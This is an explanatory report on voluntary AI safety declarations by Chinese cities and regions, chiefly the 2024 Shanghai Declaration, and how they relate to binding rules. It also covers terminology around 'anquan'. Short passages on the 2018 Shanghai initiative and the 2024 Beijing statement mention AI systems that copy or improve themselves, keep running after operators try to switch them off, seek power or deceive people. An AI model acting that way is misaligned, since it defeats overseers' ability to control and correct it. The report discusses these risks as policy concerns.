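# Voluntary AI safety declarations by Chinese cities and regions, and how they relate to binding rules

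## What counts as a local AI safety declaration in China?

Chinese cities, districts and regional groupings have begun to publish texts on how governments and companies should handle the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which the city released in July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held there every year. These texts create no legal duties, unlike the national and local laws that bind AI developers. The national government, companies, scientists and trade bodies also publish voluntary texts, some of which carry a Chinese city's name only because they were released there.

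A local declaration is a non-binding public text on AI safety or governance that a Chinese city, district, province or regional grouping issues, alone or with others. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of how Chinese government works and of a few Chinese words that English translations often fail to distinguish clearly.

### Levels of government

China is a unitary state, so local governments hold only the powers that the centre grants them. The centre consists of the Communist Party's leadership, the State Council (the cabinet) with its ministries, and the National People's Congress (the legislature). The mainland has 31 province-level governments below the centre. Most are provinces, such as Guangdong and Zhejiang, but four are cities: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. Shanghai therefore has the same rank as a province, while Shenzhen, its rival in technology, is governed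 under Guangdong. Cities are divided into districts, such as Haidian in Beijing or Pudong in Shanghai, and the larger districts run their own industrial policies.

Hong Kong and Macao are special administrative regions with their own legal systems and regulators. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, for example, has issued an AI ethics framework and a guideline on generative AI. The city's technology secretary cited both in a November 2026 speech covered in HK01's *李強：反對築數字鐵幕 孫東分享香港智能體發展* (2026). The Greater Bay Area consists of Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong. It has no government or legislature, so any text in its name must come from some other issuer, which is worth identifying.

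Every province, city and district on the mainland has two leaders. The Party secretary heads the local Party committee and holds more power. The mayor (in a province, the governor) runs the government and normally serves as the committee's deputy secretary. The Party hierarchy above them controls both appointments, and Shanghai's Party secretary by custom also sits on the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen people. A city's statements are therefore never wholly independent of the Party or the central government. Shanghai is unlikely to have published its views on global governance, at a conference that the premier opened, without clearance from above.

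The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) works across these levels. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, calls it the Party's main internet regulator. It is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, with a separate name for each role. Provinces and cities have their own cyberspace offices, which work under the local Party committee and also take direction from the CAC. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, said in a talk that the CAC led most of the work on China's binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (*AI Policy in China*). Developers must register some services with the regulator, a step called filing (备案), before opening them to the public.

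Local governments also write ordinary AI policies. Ng counted six province-level jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These policies mostly promote the industry, with some provisions on ethics and safety testing. Unlike a declaration, which only states a position, they direct a government's own departments and budgets.

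### What the titles signal

Four words often appear in the titles of voluntary texts. Each implies something about who is speaking and who, if anyone, is making a promise.

A *xuanyan* (宣言), or declaration, sets out shared beliefs and intentions, usually in the voice of an unspecified "we". The Chinese titles of the *Communist Manifesto* and the Bletchley Declaration both use the word. China and twenty-eight other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, on risks from the most advanced AI, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Sheehan points out that even that text placed no new requirements on its signatories. A document called a *xuanyan* may or may not have signatories.

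A *changyi* (倡议), or initiative, is mainly a proposal for others to act on, though the proposer may intend to act too. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is the leading example. In November 2026, the CAC put forward an initiative on the "smart internet" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc đẩy mạnh phát triển kinh tế thông minh* (2026) reported that it called on countries to cooperate on research, infrastructure and governance. The CAC issues both enforceable rules and non-binding appeals, so its name on a document does not prove that the document is binding.

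The term *gongyue* (公约) causes the most confusion in English. It literally means a common agreement, and it is the standard Chinese word both for a United Nations convention, which binds the states that ratify it, and for a code of conduct among the residents of a housing estate. With *zilü* (自律, self-discipline) in front, it means a pact in which members of an industry promise to regulate themselves. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) uses "pact" in the headline and "convention" in the article for the same document, so a reader who saw only the article might think China had concluded a treaty.

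A *chengnuo* (承诺) is a commitment, and the party that issues it should be the one making the promise. In December 2024, Chinese AI companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 17. Of the four words, this one implies the most, because a named company has said what it will do itself.

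These distinctions are not legal or linguistic rules. Drafters choose titles partly for how they sound, so calling a document a "declaration" or a "pact" does not reliably show whether it makes promises or mostly expresses hopes.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to tell from context which is meant. English distinguishes the two more clearly. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao 2026), which urges Chinese engineers to separate the terms, borrows a distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. A self-driving car that misreads the road because its sensors perform poorly has a safety problem. If an attacker tampers with its software, that is a security problem, though it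 can easily lead to the same crash.

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers could tell from the new name that its mission had changed. In Chinese, both names would ordinarily contain *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security in technical writing but would keep the titles of existing laws and standards, so official texts are likely to remain ambiguous.

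For example, in September 2024 TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published the 人工智能安全治理框架. TC260's own English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The state news agency Xinhua translated the same phrase with "security" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as did the lawyer Mark (2024) in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Someone searching in English for Chinese work on AI safety could miss the framework where it is translated as "security".

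The word *anquan* is a deeper problem than titles, because in Chinese policy it also covers political control of content. China Media Project examined standards from March 2025 that require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments had contributed to those standards, which China Media Project sees as a reason to doubt that the signatories and Western researchers mean the same thing by safety.

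Sheehan reaches a less sceptical view from a different text. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological risks. Worries about AI-generated content appear in a separate section. Sheehan infers that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The two readings are compatible, since they concern different documents and both infer the word's meaning from the surrounding text.

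That method is the only reliable one, and its result sometimes differs from the official translation. The seventh point of the Chair's Statement of the 2026 WAIC uses the term *anquan fengxian* (安全风险), which the English version translates as "security risks". Yet the same point ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control, which most English-speaking researchers would call a safety concern. In the eighth point, *anquan bushu* (安全部署) becomes "safe deployment". The Chinese text is in CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), and the English is in EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A local text can therefore be about AI safety even if its English version mentions only security, and a text with "safety" in its title may deal mostly with hacking, data or censorship.

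### Three questions to ask of any text

Neither the title nor the translation settles what a document is, so it helps to check who issued it, whom the issuers want to act, and whether anyone signs it or later reports on what they have done. The issuer determines whether the document is local. The intended actor shows whether the issuers are promising to do something themselves or urging others to do it. Without signatures or reports, outsiders have nobody in particular to hold accountable for following it.

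News reports disagree about who issued the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), which the city reposted on its own website, says "the city" released it. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) credits it to China, while Xinhua's *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024) credits it to the World AI Conference (WAIC). The reports differ because WAIC 2024 had nine hosts, which Huanqiu's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案* (2024) lists as the Shanghai government and eight national bodies, including the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

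Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is a local declaration with close backing from the central government. China Daily's wording and the byline on the official English text are good evidence that the city published it, but they don't rule out national drafting. The text, written as "we", appeals to all countries and looks forward to responses from governments, scientists and industry around the world. It has no signatories and no provision for reporting.

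**The WAIC Chair's Statement (July 2026)** came out of the same conference two years later and is a national text. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that high-level representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations attended the accompanying High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The statement is written in the voice of "the Conference", and its requests are addressed to countries and the world's leading AI companies.

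The Hindi service of the state broadcaster CRI (2026) nevertheless announced a 15-point "Shanghai Declaration" in its headline, though its summary correctly called the document a chair's statement. A chair normally issues such a statement on their own responsibility, so the governments in the room need not sign it or agree to every line. Governments did sign a separate agreement in Shanghai that week to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in the city.

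**The "Shenzhen Initiative" (November 2026)** came from business leaders, not from the city. It was the outcome document of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) CEO Summit, a business gathering held in Shenzhen just before the yearly leaders' meeting of APEC's 21 economies. Ren Hongbin, who chaired the summit and heads the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), the country's official trade promotion body, released the initiative on behalf of the Asia-Pacific business community, according to CCPIT's *Summit generálních ředitelů APEC 2026 v Šen-čenu úspěšně skončil* (2026). People's Daily Online's *APEC CEO Summit concludes in Shenzhen with first-of-its-kind initiative* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the summit's 30 years that the outcome document took this form.

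Most of the initiative concerns open trade, connectivity and growth, and only a small part concerns AI. The AI passage, which Vedomosti's *Участники саммита АТЭС призвали создать систему управления ИИ* quotes in Russian, urges APEC to build a "responsible, safe, controllable" system of AI governance that also favours innovation. (Russian, like Chinese, has a single word for safe and secure, so the quotation could mean either.) The businesses are asking governments to act, and a CCPIT official described the document beforehand as a set of recommendations to APEC's leaders and a framework for later business cooperation. One man released it in the name of a whole region's companies, which does not amount to those companies signing it.

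**The Wuzhen pact (November 2026).** Two weeks earlier, at the World Internet Conference, 20 organisations had released a self-discipline pact on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. ChinaTechNews called the document both a pact and a convention. The founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and a research institute under the industry ministry. A national federation of internet associations organised the drafting. According to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), the founders undertook to lead in carrying out the pact and to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. Unlike in the Shanghai and Shenzhen texts, the organisations making the commitments are publicly named and are also the ones supposed to carry them out. The pact is therefore a company pledge for which Wuzhen was only the venue.

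## What does the 2024 Shanghai Declaration say?

The Shanghai Declaration is about a thousand words long in English. Its five parts cover development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being, and the first two take up about three-fifths of the text. Almost every sentence begins with "we" and a verb of intention such as "agree", "will" or "encourage".

### The release

Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, released the declaration on 4 July 2024 at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He said its aim was "healthy, orderly and safe" development of AI worldwide, China Daily reported. Premier Li Qiang attended the conference, the first official of his rank to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

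The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published the English text on 5 July, and New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) also mentions an English version on the website of China's foreign ministry. In *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, a report for the Shanghai news site Shine, Zhu (2024) described the text as representing "China's stance", so even a Shanghai journalist did not treat it as purely the city's own.

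That description fits much of the declaration. The text uses "we" when it takes positions on making different countries' data protection policies compatible and on the role of the United Nations, neither of which a city can decide. Other pledges, such as training AI professionals or consulting the public, are ordinary work for a city government. The declaration does not separate the two kinds of pledge, so it is unclear which ones Shanghai made on its own behalf.

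### Promoting development

The Shanghai Declaration's section on development has seven paragraphs, and the first five are about building up the industry. They include pledges to promote research in fields from healthcare to ecology, set up platforms for technology transfer, share research resources, and spread AI through manufacturing, logistics and mining. One sentence in the section pledges to monitor and mitigate AI's effect on employment, but it mentions no measures, such as retraining or income support.

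The paragraph on data is harder to interpret. The declaration favours a "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law", although many countries' laws, including China's, restrict sending data abroad. It also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", which could mean training on biased data or shutting some countries out of useful datasets. The second reading seems more likely because the previous paragraph is a call for fair distribution of AI infrastructure and an end to technical barriers. At the conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu similarly criticised attempts to monopolise AI resources and form exclusive alliances, Xinhua reported.

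In its last two paragraphs, the Shanghai Declaration calls upon all countries to put people at the centre of AI and to ensure equal rights, opportunities and rules for every country. It encourages each country to write AI policies and laws that suit its own conditions. It also calls for anyone who supplies AI across borders to obey the receiving country's laws and respect its social system, religion and values. Under that clause, an American company that offered a chatbot in China should follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese company in Europe should follow European ones.

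The phrase "we are committed to" appears only twice in the declaration, and neither use is in a safety clause. One, in this part, is about training more AI professionals and improving skills. The other, near the end, is about using AI for social well-being.

### The safety clauses

The safety section of the Shanghai Declaration has five paragraphs. The English version uses "AI safety" in the heading and "data security" and "cybersecurity" further down, but the Chinese terms for all three contain the same word, *anquan*. The declaration attaches great importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection".

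**Data and privacy.** The Shanghai Declaration pledges to promote data protection rules, make different countries' policies interoperable and ensure that personal information is used lawfully. Interoperable policies would let a company that complies with one country's privacy law move data to another country without repeating the whole compliance process. A later paragraph pledges to combat the theft, tampering, leaking and illegal collection of personal information. Neither passage addresses questions specific to AI, such as whether developers need people's consent to train models on their data.

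**Testing and assessment.** The second paragraph, at about a hundred words, is the longest in the declaration and the most relevant to AI safety as English-speaking researchers use the term. It begins by recognising a need for stronger regulation and for reliable AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced". The declaration does not specify what should be traceable. It could mean tracing a fake video to the system that made it, or a harmful decision to the company responsible.

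The paragraph then encourages countries to pass laws and set up two systems, one to test and assess AI according to its level of risk and one to review the ethics of scientific and technological work. Under the first, for example, a tool for diagnosing cancer would face stricter checks than one that recommends songs. Countries should do this "in light of their national conditions", which leaves them to decide what the risk levels are, who does the testing and whether a failed test keeps a product off the market. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) includes testing by risk level among the solutions that China wants to offer the world. The declaration therefore recommends an approach that China already favoured, without asking other countries to adopt China's version.

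The paragraph also encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", which is the closest the safety part comes to a request to AI companies. The words "on this basis" link these norms to the laws and testing systems in the previous sentence, which suggests that self-regulation was meant to supplement law.

The declaration uses the phrase "human decision-making and supervision" once. The English text says that "we" will use AI, on the basis of such decision-making and supervision, to prevent AI risks and improve the technical capacity for governance. The phrase therefore applies to AI used as a governance tool, such as software that detects deepfakes or tests other models, and is not a general rule that people must stay in control of AI systems.

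Chinese officials stated that rule in speeches. Xinhua quoted Yin Hejun, the science minister, as telling the same conference that AI must always be subject to human oversight. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), Li Qiang had called human control a red line at the World Economic Forum in January 2024. The declaration is weaker than either statement, at least in English.

**Misuse and disinformation.** The declaration uses firmer verbs when it addresses hostile uses of AI. It says "we resolve" to strengthen cybersecurity and prevent hacking and malware, "we decide" to combat the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and make and spread disinformation, and "we will work together" to keep terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from using AI for illegal purposes. The final paragraph is softer, with an agreement to promote ethical guidelines that have broad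 international support and to prevent misuse.

The Shanghai Declaration does not define disinformation or manipulation. It says the fight against both must respect international and domestic law, but domestic law differs greatly between countries. One government could cite this clause when removing criticism of its leaders as a threat to public order, and another could cite it against foreign election interference.

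Concordia AI's one-line summary says the declaration advocates preventing AI misuse for hacking and by terrorists. The summary omits the testing clause but reflects the text's strongest emphasis. Most of the safety part concerns people who steal data, attack systems or use AI to do harm. Apart from the words "reliable" and "reliability", it contains little about harm a system might cause without an attacker, because it is badly designed or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

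### Governance, the public and well-being

The three remaining parts are short. On governance, the declaration advocates a global mechanism with the United Nations as the "main channel" and calls for a greater voice for developing countries. It encourages international organisations, enterprises, research institutes, social organisations and individuals to play "their due roles", but does not describe those roles. The declaration explicitly mentions enterprises only in this list.

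Two more clauses bear on safety. In the first, "we" agree to share policies and practices for testing, assessing, certifying and regulating AI with international organisations and professional institutes. In the second, "we" agree to strengthen accountability mechanisms "to ensure compliance". The declaration does not specify which rules must be followed. It sets none of its own, so "compliance" presumably refers to a country's existing laws.

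In the part on participation, "we" agree to involve the public in decisions through consultations, surveys and similar means, an idea that is less common in Chinese policy documents on AI. This part also makes a more conventional promise to teach people about AI and its dangers. The last part promotes AI for environmental protection, energy management, healthcare, education and care of the elderly. The declaration closes by acknowledging that implementation requires joint efforts.

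### Which clauses an outsider could check

Few of the declaration's clauses make clear both who is making the pledge and what would count as keeping it. An outsider needs to know both to check whether a pledge has been kept.

| Clause | Who acts, and the verb | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, risk-based testing and ethics review | Countries: "encourage" | Yes, from each country's laws, but a country that does nothing breaks no promise |
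| The UN as main channel for governance | "We": "support" | Yes, if "we" means China, from its votes and proposals |
| Public consultations and surveys | "We": "agree to establish" | Partly. Consultations leave a record, but the text sets no minimum |
| Platforms for technology transfer | "We": "will establish" | Partly, for the same reason |
| AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Nobody named: "recognize the need" | No. The text has no standard for any of the three |
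| Combating AI disinformation | "We": "decide" | No. The text has no definition |
| Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals | "We": "will work together" | No. The text names no measures, and police keep much of this work secret |

The clauses with the firmest verbs, "decide" and "resolve", are among the hardest to check. The clause on testing uses the weaker verb "encourage", but it is easier to check because it describes something that a government either has or lacks.

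The declaration also lacks most of the features that would make a voluntary promise easier to enforce through publicity alone. It has no signatories, reporting requirements or deadlines. It sets no thresholds, such as a level of computing power or a dangerous capability, above which a developer must run extra tests. It also puts no body in charge and sets no consequences for ignoring it.

Voluntary texts can have some of these features. In May 2024, two months before the Shanghai conference, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Concordia AI notes that the next summit, in Paris, served as the signatories' deadline. Anyone could check whether Zhipu had signed and ask in Paris what it had done.

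Cai sees the lack of a membership list as a strength, because it leaves cooperation open to every country. It does make the declaration easy to support, since governments can welcome it without taking on any duties, but it also makes the extent of agreement easy to overstate. New Atlas ran a headline saying that the United States and China "agree humanity must come first", though no American official had signed the declaration. The article also describes a separate, China-led UN resolution that the United States had co-sponsored a few days earlier.

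The declaration names types of action, such as sharing testing practices, but no budget, programme or responsible office, so Cai's further claim that it offers "concrete strategies" for cooperation is generous. Shanghai set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in the same month, which might have served as such an office. But the declaration gives it no role, and Concordia AI had found no news of its activity by early 2025.

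*Emerging Trends in Global AI Governance Bilingual Edition* (2025), from the Center for Global AI Innovation and Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, appears to be a follow-up. It covers developments "since the Shanghai Declaration," includes the views of 12 experts from several countries, and concludes that the technical and security risks of AI remain inadequately addressed. However, it covers global AI governance in general and does not check who has carried out which clause of the declaration.

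### Does development come before safety?

The day after the declaration's release, Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said that it puts the development of the AI industry before security, which is rare among AI initiatives (Jin and Qian, 2024, *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*). Jin and Qian paraphrase the remark and give no reasons for it, so Lu may have meant the order of the declaration's parts or the priorities behind them.

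The declaration covers development in its first part and safety in its second. The introduction follows the same order, underlining the need to promote AI "while ensuring" safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. This wording makes development the main goal and safety a condition on it.

Length is weaker evidence because the comparison depends on which passages are counted. The development part has seven paragraphs and about 340 English words, while the safety part has five paragraphs and about 270 words. But the last two development paragraphs, on equality between countries and respect for national laws, have little to do with industry. Without them, the development part has about 225 words, fewer than the safety part. Safety still has slightly more text if the roughly 65 words on AI for well-being are then counted as development and the roughly 55 words on testing and accountability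 in the governance part are counted as safety.

Lu is right about the order, but the text does not support a stronger claim that the drafters neglected safety in favour of industry. The declaration uses "committed" for development and "resolve" and "decide" for safety, so the verbs are not clear evidence of neglect either. Cai, who teaches at Fudan, even says the declaration emphasises safety and ethics.

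The declaration's order, with development before safety, looks unusual beside the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a summit devoted to safety. It looks less unusual beside China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which Cai says the declaration was meant to extend. The English version of that initiative, in the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Full Text* (2023), calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". That principle doesn't give development priority, although the phrase names it first. The Shanghai conference was also a trade fair, with agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), and a text that opened with dangers would have been out of place there.

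### Extreme risks from frontier systems

Researchers worry that frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, could help people make biological weapons or escape human control. The declaration mentions neither danger. Its English text does not refer to weapons or contain the words "frontier", "catastrophic" or "loss of control".

The declaration's closest references to extreme risks are general. The introduction mentions "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", and both it and the governance section use the word "controllability". The clause on terrorists could cover an attempt to build a biological weapon with AI's help, but it refers only to "illegal activities", which would include fraud. These phrases are broad enough to include extreme risks, but they would not bring them to mind for a reader who wasn't already worried about them.

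The Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed eight months earlier, is much more direct. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as its main areas of concern. The Shanghai text covers cybersecurity and disinformation but not biotechnology.

The declaration left this out even though people in Shanghai were aware of it. On the opening day, experts at a conference forum discussed the governance of frontier AI, and the city newspaper Wenhui Bao (2024) wrote in its report that countries needed practical cooperation to guard against "extreme risks" (极端风险) from AI's rapid development. The next day, Concordia AI (2024) held its own forum at the conference. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, spoke about loss of control and existential risk,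 and proposed that 10% of AI research and development go to safety. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened that forum. He cited the Bletchley Declaration and said the city would explore both tests for large models and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. His speech was more specific about what Shanghai itself might do for AI safety than the declaration the city had released the day before.

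The Shanghai Declaration may have kept to dangers that almost every government already condemns, such as terrorism and hacking, to attract as many supporters as possible. Official reluctance to discuss other dangers is a less convincing explanation, because TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discussed both biological misuse and loss of control just two months later.

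## What do other city and regional texts say?

The Shanghai Declaration does not mention extreme risks, but an earlier Shanghai text touched on them. In September 2018, experts at WAIC asked for safety checks on machines that could improve or copy themselves. In May 2019, Beijing institutions published principles that mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Shanghai released another initiative that July. A district government helped found the West Bund Dialogue, a network for discussing AI safety, in the same month as the Shanghai Declaration.

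Local governments have also set up laboratories, institutes and testing centres for AI safety. Some of these offer services, such as model testing, that the city and regional texts only recommend.

### Shanghai's initiatives of 2018 and 2019

The Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development (人工智能安全发展上海倡议) came out on 18 September 2018 at a WAIC forum. Its English title translates the single word *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure". In *Security paramount in AI field*, China Daily reporter He Wei (2018) attributed the pledge to "industry experts and academicians" without naming an issuing body or any signatories. The city co-hosted the conference and the text bears its name, but it's unclear whether the city government helped write it.

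The initiative called for risk assessment and security oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines". A system that rewrites itself could gain untested abilities, and one that copies itself could keep running after its operators try to switch it off. The initiative also covered privacy, fair algorithms and the danger to world peace from military misuse of AI. It proposed a liability mechanism for deciding who is responsible for AI safety in each type of use.

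Wenhui Bao's report of 20 September 2018 on the forum gives some of the reasoning behind these points. Liability is hard to assign because a machine's owner seems the obvious person to blame when it injures someone, but the software developer may have determined its behaviour. Privacy is hard to protect because AI can combine seemingly unrelated data to work out a person's habits or character, even from anonymised records. Algorithms are hard to supervise because companies treat them as trade secrets, most people couldn't understand the code, and sometimes even the programmers can't explain a particular decision.

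According to the newspaper, the initiative's backers conceded that they could see some of AI's dangers but needed to think more about the right response. That admission is unusually frank for a public declaration, and it helps explain why the text, as He Wei summarised it, has goals but few methods.

A day later, a legal seminar at the same conference released a separate Shanghai initiative on AI and the rule of law (人工智能与未来法治构建上海倡议). More than 250 people attended, and Gong Dao'an, a vice mayor, spoke. Experts there wanted laws, ethical norms and the capacity to assess and control AI's safety. Two "Shanghai initiatives" in two days suggest that the organisers of individual forums could put the city's name on a text fairly easily.

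The city's role is much clearer in the 2019 initiative. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) dates the committee and its Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai to 2 July 2019. Shine's undated *Shanghai moves to beef up online security* places the same event on a Tuesday, and 2 July 2019 was a Tuesday.

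Shine called the text a "government initiative". The commission described it as both the committee's first initiative document and Shanghai's declaration to the country and the world. Its chairman ran the meeting, a deputy secretary-general of the city government spoke, and officials from the CAC attended under the agency's Party name. Neither account mentions signatories.

The 2019 initiative has eight aims: facing the future, putting people first, clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation. According to Shine's report, the initiative calls for developers to be able to explain their algorithms, armed forces to use AI prudently, and countries to agree on worldwide standards, because incompatible technologies and policies could create security risks.

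At least five of the eight aims match points that He Wei reported the year before. The commission also wrote that the initiative starts from "protecting the future of human beings", which is close to the theme of the 2018 forum. The 2019 text may therefore be the 2018 one with a new sponsor, although neither the commission nor Shine mentions the earlier version. If it is, it may still include the oversight of self-improving machines under "facing the future", but neither account mentions this.

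The city certainly added an organisation. He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became the committee's director, and a cybersecurity research institute in Shanghai provided its secretariat. The committee's members came from universities, research institutes and companies. Its tasks included long-term planning, evaluating major projects and studying security in important areas of use. It also invited companies, universities and international organisations worldwide to submit papers and examples of good practice, and promised results at that year's WAIC.

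The 2019 initiative thus had a responsible body, a first task and a deadline. The better-known Shanghai Declaration has none of these. But the committee could only advise, and its remit was the healthy development of the AI industry. Collecting examples of good practice doesn't oblige anyone to follow them.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, led the release of the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, about five weeks before Shanghai's committee met. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the other issuers were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Representatives signed an endorsement that day. The companies took part through their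 league, so the principles don't include a separate promise from each company.

The Beijing city government isn't on that list. It is connected to the principles through BAAI, which Packt Hub's *Following EU, China releases AI Principles* describes as backed by the city and the national science ministry. According to TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), the ministry very likely approved the text, but the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it. On a strict reading, the principles are a statement by research institutions, one of which the city supports, rather than a local declaration.

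TechNode also called the principles the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. Shanghai's 2018 initiative is eight months older but doesn't name its issuer, so the claim is true only if the initiative doesn't count as a public-sector text.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) contains 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The full text lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter. Three of the principles address safety in a way that later local texts mostly do not.

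The "Control Risks" principle lists security for data, "safety and security" for the AI system, and safety for the environment it operates in. This comes close to distinguishing harm done to a system from harm done by it, a distinction that Chinese texts often blur. A hospital's diagnostic software, for example, would have to keep patient records private, resist tampering and avoid giving dangerous advice.

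"Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It also suggests "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. "Harmony and Cooperation" warns against a "malicious AI race", in which countries or companies might cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other.

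Other principles are closer to ordinary consumer protection. People should give informed consent when an AI system affects their rights, and they should be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens. Developers should reduce bias and make their systems easier to explain and audit. The principles also urge caution about uses of AI that could have a huge effect on employment.

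Nearly every sentence in the principles uses "should", and none gives a criterion for deciding whether a developer has complied. One principle is that more detailed guidelines should be written for particular fields, but it gives no deadline and assigns the work to nobody. Zeng presented the text mainly as outreach to other countries, telling Xinhua that it reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

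Another text with Beijing's name is much more specific about extreme risks, but it comes from scientists rather than the city. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists, agreed on what Concordia AI calls the Beijing statement. It drew five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people.

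### The West Bund Dialogue

The West Bund Dialogue of July 2024 takes its name from a riverside area in Shanghai's Xuhui district. Its founding text, *西岸对话*, lists 29 initiators, including one local government, Xuhui's. The others include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Internet Society of China and research centres at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Huawei joined as a company, while Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and SenseTime took part through their research institutes.

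Because a district government co-issued it, the founding text is a local declaration, although most of its backers are academic. The initiators commit themselves to setting up a network with four principles:

- The public principle favours openness and wide benefit. Members should share what they know about AI risks and build safety tools that others can use.
- The scientific principle asks scientists, companies and regulators to learn about safety as the technology develops and to reach agreement gradually.
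- The responsible principle calls for several kinds of rules, some more binding than others, with stricter duties where the risk is higher.
- The agile principle calls for quick responses to new risks and for revising safety measures in the light of experience.

The responsible principle is the most relevant to how voluntary texts relate to law, because it treats them as parts of one system. For instance, a company might follow an industry code for a translation tool but face legal duties for software that controls a power station. The text doesn't specify where one should give way to the other.

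The network planned to hold regular meetings between government, industry and researchers; share resources such as standards and model cases, which members would review for each other; educate the public about AI; and take part in international discussions. Its founders hoped for a "comedy of the commons" (公地喜剧), a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource by overusing it. Companies can share safety knowledge without using it up, since a good test that one company uses is still available to the others.

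Although the network is devoted to AI safety, its founding text mentions "various risks" and stresses how uncertain they are without listing any. That may be reasonable for a group that wants to find out what the risks are, but it also made the text easy for 29 very different organisations to accept. The text sets no schedule for the meetings and creates no secretariat. It is unclear whether the members have met regularly since 2024.

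### The Greater Bay Area's laboratory and standards group

In the Greater Bay Area, a joint laboratory for the safety and development of generative AI opened on 15 September 2025 in Hetao, a technology zone on Shenzhen's border with Hong Kong. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025) reported that Guangdong's provincial cyberspace office and the Guangdong branch of the national computer emergency response team lead the lab. Its founders are government bodies, companies, universities, research institutes and media organisations.

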